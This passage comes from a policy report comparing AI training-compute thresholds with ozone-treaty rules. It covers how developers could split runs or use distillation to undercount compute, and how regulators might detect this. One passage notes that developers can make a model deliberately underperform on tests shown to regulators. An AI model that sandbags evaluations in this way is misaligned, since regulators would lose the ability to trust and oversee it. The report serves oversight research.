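The 10²⁵ row is a poor bargain for a developer trying to avoid the European threshold. The developer would spend $31 million on hardware for a model no better than one it could have trained openly with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Matching the quality of a well-designed run above 10²⁵ FLOP would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Distributed training also wastes much of the work, which raises the true total. The 10²⁵ run performs about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so an accurate count under the EU rules would be higher than for training in one place.

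Rahman found that these costs rise much less steeply if developers can use larger sites, and the EU Act doesn't require anybody to register a cluster. The costs may also be overestimated because Rahman usually assumed that techniques would work worse beyond the scale at which researchers had tested them. Covenant-72B achieved about nine times as much compression as his simulator originally assumed, and he has since updated the simulator. He recommended registering clusters by memory as well as speed, and combining this with evidence from chip tracking, financial records and whistleblowers.

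Rahman called the possibility of evasion a severe challenge, while Seferis and Fist judged detection likely to be feasible. Their conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Rahman considered a developer that owns its hardware and avoids cloud providers. But his results narrow the margin for traffic checks. Seferis and Fist believed that communication during a frontier model's training would be detectable even after a thousandfold cut, and the connections Rahman modelled are thousands of times slower than those in a modern data centre.

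### Has anyone done it deliberately?

Seferis and Fist, Rahman, and Pistillo and Villalobos all wrote about hypothetical developers, and none reported a real company that had split a run to avoid a threshold. Some groups have published distributed training methods, but an evader would keep its methods secret.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence about the future, because almost no enforcement has taken place that could have found one. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began.

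Developers have also had little to gain from splitting a run. If distributed training triples the cost, a run that needs $31 million of hardware when split would need about $10 million in one place, so the developer would pay about $20 million extra to avoid evaluations, paperwork and security measures. A legal chain of modifications costs far less, but the developer has to share the model with other companies.

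A ban would give developers the strongest reason to split a training run, and Scher and colleagues proposed one at 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which splitting is cheapest. Rahman's simulator estimates that the hardware for a split run of that size would cost only $1.6 million, with almost no loss of quality.

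## What could reveal an AI undercount from outside?

Air measurements exposed the unreported CFC-11 because every tonne that escapes ends up in the same atmosphere, which anyone with a good instrument can sample without any producer's consent. Computation leaves no such trace, so after a training run ends, only the developer's and cloud provider's records show how many operations it took. Outsiders can observe only what computing requires, such as chips, buildings and electricity, and the finished model. The table compares these signals with air measurements.

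| Signal | How much it covers | Who can collect it | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gases in the air | All emissions, after mixing | Anyone with instruments and a suitable site | Nobody's |
| Power use and buildings | Mostly large sites | Anyone who buys satellite images | Nobody's |
| Chip sales | Most legal sales | Analysts who read company accounts | Partly the chip makers' |
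| Estimates of one model's compute | Models with some published details | Anyone | Partly the developer's |
| Capability tests | Models that outsiders can use | Anyone with access | The developer's, to release the model |
| Meters inside chips | Potentially every operation | Whoever can read the meter | The chip maker's and usually the owner's |

### Power and buildings

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and a large data centre has to release that heat outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find a site through news reports or satellite images, identify the cooling units on the roof or around the building, and count the fans. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products uses the type, size and number of units to estimate cooling capacity, and then the power of the computing equipment. The researchers then work out which chips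 the owner probably installed and how many that power could run.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each at a Google data centre in Omaha. From these, its model estimated a power capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two either way, but Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a larger error. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the wrong cooling model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

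The method also works where the owner publishes little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a common unit of computing power.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch's database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. It misses many sites below 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips. Contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret, so researchers may know a site's capacity without knowing who uses it.

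Power readings have a similar weakness. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. He found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

### Chips sold, smuggled and moved

Chip sales give a second estimate of capacity. Companies seldom disclose exact numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them, and most of its 90% ranges span about a factor of two. Its totals can also contain ordinary mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, an April 2026 correction to its chip-ownership data removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, because the researchers had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from another category.

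Smuggled chips are a larger blind spot. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

Trade statistics allow a check similar to comparing top-down and bottom-up emissions. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The two governments kept separate records of the same trade, so neither controlled both figures. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since countries also classify goods differently.

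Regulators could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded challenge from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari considers a software version feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. But the chip has to run the software, and a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing.

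### Estimating one model's compute

Outside researchers can estimate a model's training compute with the same two methods that developers use, if they know enough about the hardware or the model. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a third method for models with few published details. For each test, researchers fit a curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known. They then find the amount of compute at which the curves match the new model's scores.

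Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much its researchers had to assume. The table shows each grade's 90% range for a model estimated at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Grade | Factor either way | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ |

The estimate for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports about its training. Even a "confident" estimate would have to exceed 3 × 10²⁵ before its whole range lay above the European threshold. Outside estimates are far too coarse to detect an undercount by a factor of 1.3, such as a provider reporting 8.5 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵.

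The definitions also differ, because Epoch records fine-tuning separately from its main training total, while the European count includes it. Even a perfect outside estimate of pre-training could therefore be lower than the figure a provider ought to report.

These methods are better suited to finding candidates for a closer look. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Its researchers examined image and video services individually because no standard tests existed for them. Epoch AI acknowledges that such lists are less complete further below the frontier, because developers document smaller models less often.

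### A ceiling for 100,000 chips

Knowing the size of a cluster, outsiders can calculate how much computation it could have performed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its 16-bit peak. For 100,000 of them running for 90 days at 35% utilisation:

- 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 27 times the European threshold and almost three times the Californian one. The cluster would draw about 140 MW by Epoch AI's formula for power use, so its cooling equipment would probably be visible in satellite images.

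The figure is a practical ceiling. At the 30% to 50% utilisation that Epoch considers typical for large training runs, the total would be between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 3.9 × 10²⁶. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double these totals, and the absolute limit, with 8-bit arithmetic and no idle time, is about 1.5 × 10²⁷.

A ceiling is most useful for clearing small companies. A company with access to only 1,000 H100s for 90 days could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations under the same assumptions, so it would be unlikely to have crossed the European threshold in that time. The ceiling rules out almost nothing for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 35% utilisation, those chips could perform 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, or 470 times the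 threshold.

An observer also can't tell from the ceiling how the developer divided the computation. The table gives the computation for four uses of the 100,000 chips in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the European threshold is 10.

| How the developer used 272 units | Computation in the final training of models for sale |
|---|---|
| One pre-training run | 272 |
| Half on research and development, of which 9.6% went to final training runs | 13 |
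| 264 to train an unsold teacher, 8 to distil a student | 8 |
| Answering users' questions | 0 |

The second row follows OpenAI's pattern. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

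These are shares of spending. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation in experiments than in final runs, so final runs probably accounted for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. The 13 units might also cover several models, each below the threshold. In the last row, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per question, the cluster could answer 3 billion questions a day.

Satellite images of the data centre would look much the same in all four cases. Air measurements capture the quantity that causes the harm, so a reliable total for CFC-11 mattered regardless of who had released it. But a reliable total for a cluster's compute gives little indication of how much any one model used.

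### Declared and undeclared runs

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and his co-authors treated understating a run and hiding it altogether as separate problems.

One proposal is to have every provider report two estimates of a declared run's compute, one from hardware and one from parameters, and to compare them. A gap of more than tenfold, or a conflict with other information from the provider, would be evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could add an estimate from the model's energy consumption, which providers must document under the Act. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so a gap smaller than tenfold is harder to interpret.

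Suppose a provider declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to occupy 10,000 H100s for about 26 days at 35% utilisation. Energy records show that the cluster ran for 90 days, long enough for 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation. The gap is 3.4-fold, too large for ordinary measurement error. The provider might have used the other 64 days for exempt experiments. A regulator should ask for logs in such a case, even though the gap is too small to trigger the tenfold test.

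The comparison also fails if a provider falsifies all its figures consistently. Heim and his co-authors acknowledged that the comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because the provider supplies the information. Cloud companies' records would be more independent, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or voluntary disclosure.

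The study suggested looking for undeclared runs by mapping who owns or rents large clusters. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. Regulators could require chip vendors to disclose large sales, then check whether any company with enough chips was selling a model in the EU without notifying the Commission. The study treated satellite surveillance and energy tracking as intrusive, and perhaps best kept for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

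It also recommended protected channels for whistleblowers. Employees may know how a company divided its chips between training and inference, which images of a building can't show. Investigators got similar inside information about CFC-11 by asking foam companies what they were using.

### Checks inside the hardware

Hardware could eventually supply some of the missing records. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated several as deployable now, including physical inspections, cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring. The checks that would help most in detecting an undercount are less mature.

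- **Counting operations on the chip.** H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and power. Their makers designed them for debugging, and firmware can reach them, so an owner determined to cheat might tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.
- **Signed statements about a workload.** A protected area of a chip can certify which code it ran without revealing the code. The H100 has such an area, but Ansari reports that current versions do not support jobs across many chips, as frontier training requires.
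- **Proof of training.** The developer periodically saves the model's weights and records which data it used. An inspector reruns a sample of the steps and checks that they lead to the next saved version. Researchers have not yet developed a provably secure and efficient protocol for this.

A meter would give a better total than a satellite image, but it couldn't separate training from inference on its own. Training logs could, and if they also recorded where the data came from, they might reveal a teacher model. Owners would have to keep the logs and admit inspectors, so unlike air sampling, neither check could be done without the owner's knowledge.

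Ansari argues that these devices need only make tampering evident, a standard he compares to the one used in nuclear inspections. That seems achievable sooner than building a chip nobody can alter. But if development had started in April 2026, secure meters would be in widespread use between late 2031 and 2034 on the estimated timeline.

### A model that is too good for its count

Heim and his co-authors also proposed investigating models that perform "unusually well for their reported compute". More training compute usually brings higher scores, so a high score suggests a large amount of compute.

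Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that scores as well as earlier models trained with 9 × 10²⁵. The provider may have left out nine-tenths of the computation, or it may have used a better method. By the estimates given earlier, newer reasoning methods cut pre-training compute about tenfold, and the best distilled models needed 2.5 times less compute. If the two savings multiplied, an honest developer could appear to have understated its total by a factor of 25.

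Distillation would set off the alarm for a somewhat different reason. The student model did benefit from computation missing from its count, but the provider may lawfully leave that computation out. Carbon tetrachloride raised a similar difficulty, because air measurements correctly showed extra gas but much of it probably came from lawful production.

Small understatements would not set off the alarm, although developers just above a threshold have the most reason to make them. The alarm works best against very large understatements, such as declaring 9 × 10²⁴ for a run of 10²⁷. A run that size would also need so many chips that other evidence might expose it first.

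An inefficient developer could hide a larger understatement than an efficient one. The AI publication Transformer reported that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A developer whose model scored this low for the computation used could declare much less, and the scores would look normal for the declared amount.

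Comparing a model only with others from the same period would remove some false alarms, because general progress affects the whole comparison group. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI limited its curves to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The first company to discover a better method would still stand out until its competitors caught up.

An unusual score is therefore a reason to request records rather than evidence of a false report. A developer with a better method could demonstrate it in a smaller run, and one that used distillation would have the teacher model's outputs among its training data. Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. Heim and his co-authors warned that developers can make a model underperform on tests, and that the model a regulator tests may differ from the one on sale. A developer willing to falsify its compute total could use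 either tactic to avoid an unusual score.

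## Which repairs worked for ozone, and which suit AI?

The 1987 treaty included two ways to change its rules, and they work at very different speeds. An adjustment changes the limits on a chemical that the treaty already lists, and it binds every Party. An amendment can add chemicals or new kinds of rule, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

### Adjustments and amendments

Both procedures draw on reviews of the control measures, which the Parties conduct at least every four years with help from expert panels on science, environmental effects and technology. Under Article 2 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the Parties can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical or change its ozone-depletion potential (ODP). The Secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The Parties try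 to reach consensus, but can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote as a last resort. It normally takes effect six months after the United Nations, the treaty's depositary, sends it to governments, according to the notes to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

At their London meeting in June 1990, the Parties tightened the limits on the original CFCs and halons by adjustment and added methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride and ten more CFCs by amendment. The dates are in two publications from Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991) and *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The table adds two later adjustments, from the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

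| Change | Adopted | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 |
| London Amendment | June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 25 |
| Copenhagen adjustments | November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 |
| Vienna adjustments | December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8 |

Even after an amendment enters into force, countries can take many years to join it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that Angola accepted the London Amendment only in June 2011. The United States ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in March 1994, but Zambia did not until October 2007 (UN Treaty Collection). By December 2014, all 197 Parties had ratified every amendment up to 1999 (full list in *Status of Ratification*). The 2016 Kigali Amendment took 13 months to reach the 20 ratifications it needed to enter into force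 (IISD 2017), but 25 countries had still not joined it in July 2026.

The Parties put pressure on slow countries through trade. According to a memo from the Global Atmosphere Division, a government office, a country that had neither ratified the London Amendment nor supplied the relevant data by 12 May 1993 would count as a non-Party for the newly listed chemicals. The Parties would then stop trading those chemicals with it.

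The two procedures worked best in sequence. Once the London Amendment had listed methyl chloroform, the Parties could use the faster procedure on it. At Copenhagen, three months after the amendment took effect, they brought its phase-out date forward from 2005 to the end of 1995.

An adjustment can also correct the count itself. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) from 0.7 to 0.6 in 1995.

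Other gaps needed a new kind of rule, which required another amendment. In 1997 the Parties agreed that each country would license its imports and exports of controlled substances, starting by 2000 for countries that had ratified by then. Inspectors can compare licence records from both sides of a border. Licences also cover recycled gas. Because recycled gas does not count as production, smugglers have reason to pass off new gas as recycled.

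### How long known gaps stayed open

The table shows how long it took to close five gaps after the Parties or researchers knew about them.

| Gap | Known by | What happened | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl chloroform not listed | February 1979 | First limit in 1993 | 14 years |
| HCFC limits omitted production | 1992 | Parties agreed a production limit in 1999 | 7 years |
| Unreported CFC-11 production | May 2018 | Emissions fell back in 2019 | About 1 year |
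| Feedstock losses far above 0.5% | 2016 | Exemption unchanged in November 2026 | 10 years so far |
| Dichloromethane not listed | 2017 | Still unlisted in November 2026 | 9 years so far |

Eight of the 14 years for methyl chloroform came before the treaty existed. The starting dates are also debatable, since evidence usually builds up gradually.

The CFC-11 gap closed fastest because China needed only to enforce an existing ban. Feedstock losses show most clearly why other repairs take longer. Feedstocks are already controlled substances, and some lawyers think the Parties could narrow the exemption by adjustment. That would take less than a year and a half, with six months' notice and then eight to ten months until entry into force. The slow part has been persuading governments to restrict products that industry wants to sell. A faster procedure for changing AI rules would still depend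 on that persuasion.

The expiring exemption was the repair that depended least on new agreement. Exemptions for critical uses of methyl bromide ended unless the Parties renewed them, so the limit applied if they could not agree. A permanent exemption, such as the one for feedstock, stays in place until the Parties agree to change it.

### Counting the teacher

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AI that surpasses people across the board, proposed the widest count. It would include every computation whose result could have changed the model's output. For a distilled model, that includes training the teacher as well as the student. The count goes back through earlier models and stops only where a person has made a significant change to the input.

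In the ledger in the section on counting rules, the developer of an invented student model used 62 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, including 50 × 10²⁴ to train the teacher. The European rules count 11 × 10²⁴, or 9 × 10²⁴ if the developer publishes its synthetic data. Aguirre's rule counts all 62 × 10²⁴, so the developer can't lower the count by publishing the data or leaving the teacher unsold.

The drawback is that even a tiny contribution from a large model adds all of that model's training compute to the count. A student who fine-tunes a small model on ten thousand answers from a frontier model would have to count the frontier model's training compute, which its owner may never have disclosed. Web pages written by AI raise the same problem on a larger scale. The exception for human changes also invites disputes, because a company could have staff edit generated text and claim that the compute behind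 it no longer counts. Aguirre also leaves out trial models that people discard, so developers would gain from having a person approve each choice.

A narrower rule would count the teacher only when the same company, or an affiliate, trained it. This is an inference from the gaps described earlier, not a proposal by Aguirre or the European Commission. The ledger's total would be 61 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company would have all the records it needed. The rule would miss students trained on another company's model, including the disputed cases of 2026, but it would cover the companies best placed to use an unsold teacher.

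If ten student models were trained from one teacher model, each student's total would include all of the teacher's compute. This double counting is harmless under a per-model threshold because the regulator never adds the students' totals together. Under a cap on a country's total compute, however, the teacher's compute would be counted ten times.

### Counting fine-tuning and reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two changes that need less information. They would count fine-tuning once its total across all instalments exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They wrote this rule for the United States because the European count already includes all of a provider's own fine-tuning.

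The 15% cut-off is roughly the extra compute needed for a 2% improvement in predicting text, which is twice the variation expected from chance. It exempts the many small fine-tuners but covers companies that retrain a model under another name.

The weakness is that predicting text is a poor measure of what modern post-training adds. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero in a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. The researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that this took one-fifth as much compute as pre-training, which the 15% rule would count. At the lower estimate of 3.75% given earlier, the rule would count none of it. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves noted a clearer exception, a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

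Their second proposal assumes that reusing a model cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, and lowers the threshold to match. A distilled model would face a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in Europe and 10²⁵ in the United States. The regulator would need to know only that the model had a teacher. Alternatively, they suggest regulating any student whose teacher is above the ordinary threshold.

The table applies these rules to the ledger's model, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The American rows cover pre-training and reinforcement learning, which total 9.

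| Rule | Count | Threshold | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current European rules | 11 (9 if the data is public) | 10 | Yes (no if the data is public) |
| Aguirre's count, European threshold | 62 | 10 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning counts above 15%, American threshold | 9 | 100 | No |
| Tenfold saving, European threshold | 11 (9 if the data is public) | 1 | Yes |
| Tenfold saving, American threshold | 9 | 10 | No |

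The reinforcement learning in the ledger equals half the pre-training compute, so it easily passes the 15% test, but counting it still leaves the model far below the American threshold. The tenfold rule is more effective, although the model would still narrowly avoid the American threshold.

A factor of ten favors the regulator, because the best distilled language models that Pistillo and Villalobos examined needed only 2.5 times less compute. Their higher figure came partly from reinforcement-learning agents, which needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier agent but only two to five times less to surpass it. The rule would also have to define reuse, because if a little generated text in the training data counted, the lower threshold would apply to almost every new language model.

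They proposed a similar discount for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. Savings in experiments ranged from 20% to 76%, so the European threshold for such models would fall to between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each discount makes the rule more accurate when regulators write it, but also gives developers another category to dispute.

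### A separate limit for post-training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and data. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list.

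The lower limit for post-training works as a rough weight by treating each operation there as ten times as significant. Scher and colleagues had another reason for it, which was to stop large modifications to existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and a treaty could not recall them, since anyone can download many of them.

The draft would also stop developers from lowering the count through their choice of number format. They would have to report either their total or its equivalent in standard 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

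Even these limits are high compared with the compute that some effective post-training uses. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model on R1's answers took roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring starts. Lowering that threshold would subject ordinary researchers to monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose 10²² partly because 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, need around a week to reach it, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident.

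Their draft can also change faster than the ozone treaty. The head of its technical body could alter a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first include only the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The technical body could also exempt safe uses, such as medical technology, from the limits, but the draft sets no end date for these exemptions. It would be simple to add yearly renewal, which the ozone treaty requires for critical uses of methyl bromide.

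### Limiting inference

Aguirre proposed a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the rate at which an AI system computes its outputs, alongside a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. The rate cap is meant to stop very capable systems from working much faster than people can follow. Chips could enforce it by connecting only to approved chips or by requiring a licence that runs out after a set amount of computing.

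The cap would do little against a developer that replaces training with longer reasoning. In the earlier example, a company solved 10,000 hard problems with 10¹⁷ FLOP each, or 10²¹ in total. That would take ten seconds at Aguirre's limit. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 10% of peak speed would need less than three hours, at a thousandth of the permitted rate.

Pistillo and Villalobos addressed the trade by proposing to convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, they put normal inference at about 10¹¹ FLOP. A thousand times more inference would count as a hundredfold increase in training, which would take the model to 10²⁶ FLOP.

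Normal use is hard to define. A model of that size uses about 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, so an ordinary answer of several hundred tokens would already be hundreds of times above normal. If the regulator measured inference per token instead, longer reasoning would not raise the figure. The rate of exchange also varies by task, and whoever runs the model decides how long it reasons, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot control.

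Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft concentrates on preventing training and that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". They want to stop anyone from training dangerous models, because once such models exist a regulator would have to control their use as well as training. They concede that the draft depends on advances continuing to need large training runs, and cite OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that this may be changing.

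The draft is already intrusive. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would update their registers of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any, much as the ozone treaty requires licences for trade. Inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference, and to limit inference, they would also need to know how much computation each task used.

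### Judging capabilities or companies

The EU already has two of the proposed repairs. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how the European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold when algorithms or hardware improve, and add benchmarks and other indicators. This resembles an adjustment under the ozone treaty, except that it doesn't need the agreement of nearly 200 governments. The Commission can also designate a model by its capabilities, which is closer to adding a chemical to the treaty's list, but without ratification.

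Designation is the best available answer to distillation, since it can cover a strong student model however its developer trained it. It also deals with post-training and chains of modifications by different companies. Its main drawback is that it normally comes after the model exists, while a compute threshold can require precautions during training. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Designation also depends on regulators finding the model and on tests that its developer has not manipulated.

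Changing the threshold is easier but repairs less. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued in a joint article that regular updates would be enough if only pre-training methods were improving. Updates are probably not enough when developers also gain capability from teacher models, reward models and tools, because a lower threshold still doesn't count the computation they use. Halving the CFC limit likewise did nothing to restrict methyl chloroform.

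The same writers suggested regulating organisations instead of models, which would avoid arguments about what counts as training, but they didn't work out a design. One version would place duties on any company whose yearly AI computation, or spending on it, exceeded a set amount. The company in the ledger would then gain nothing from publishing data, using its own teacher model or moving work from pre-training to inference, just as a country gains nothing by splitting CFC production among its factories.

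A rule based on company size has different gaps. It could miss a small firm that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model, or each company in a chain that modifies a model in turn. It would also impose unnecessary duties on a large firm that makes only harmless models, and a company near the limit could avoid it by splitting into affiliates unless the regulator counted them together. The regulator could cover more cases than with either measure alone by using company size to decide who must keep records and capabilities to decide which models need tests. That would also require the most staff, which the Commission may not have.

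### Why fixed numbers weaken

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years and 1.2 × 10²³ in four. Their own ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, but after a little over four years a developer could reach the capability it was meant to prevent with 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins.

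Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A threshold lowered on a fixed schedule would still be too high after a jump of that size.

The Parties sometimes revise an ODP because scientists have measured it better, but a tonne of CFC-11 does about as much damage whoever makes it. An AI threshold, by contrast, goes out of date even if the regulator measured everything correctly at the start. Similarly, Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even caps below current training runs would not halt progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

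Lowering the limit every year has its own drawback. Each cut covers more developers, who have fewer resources, and requires inspectors to watch for smaller amounts of hardware. If the limit of 16 H100s fell threefold a year, it would be below a single chip within three years. Aguirre acknowledges that cheaper chips would add to the problem, because smaller and less expensive clusters could reach any given limit.

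Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better training methods as well as computation. They call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but think their treaty would fail without them. Such a restriction would be far out of proportion for rules that only require tests and reports. Those rules can still work when their number goes out of date, provided that someone has the power and staff to revise it and to designate the models it misses.
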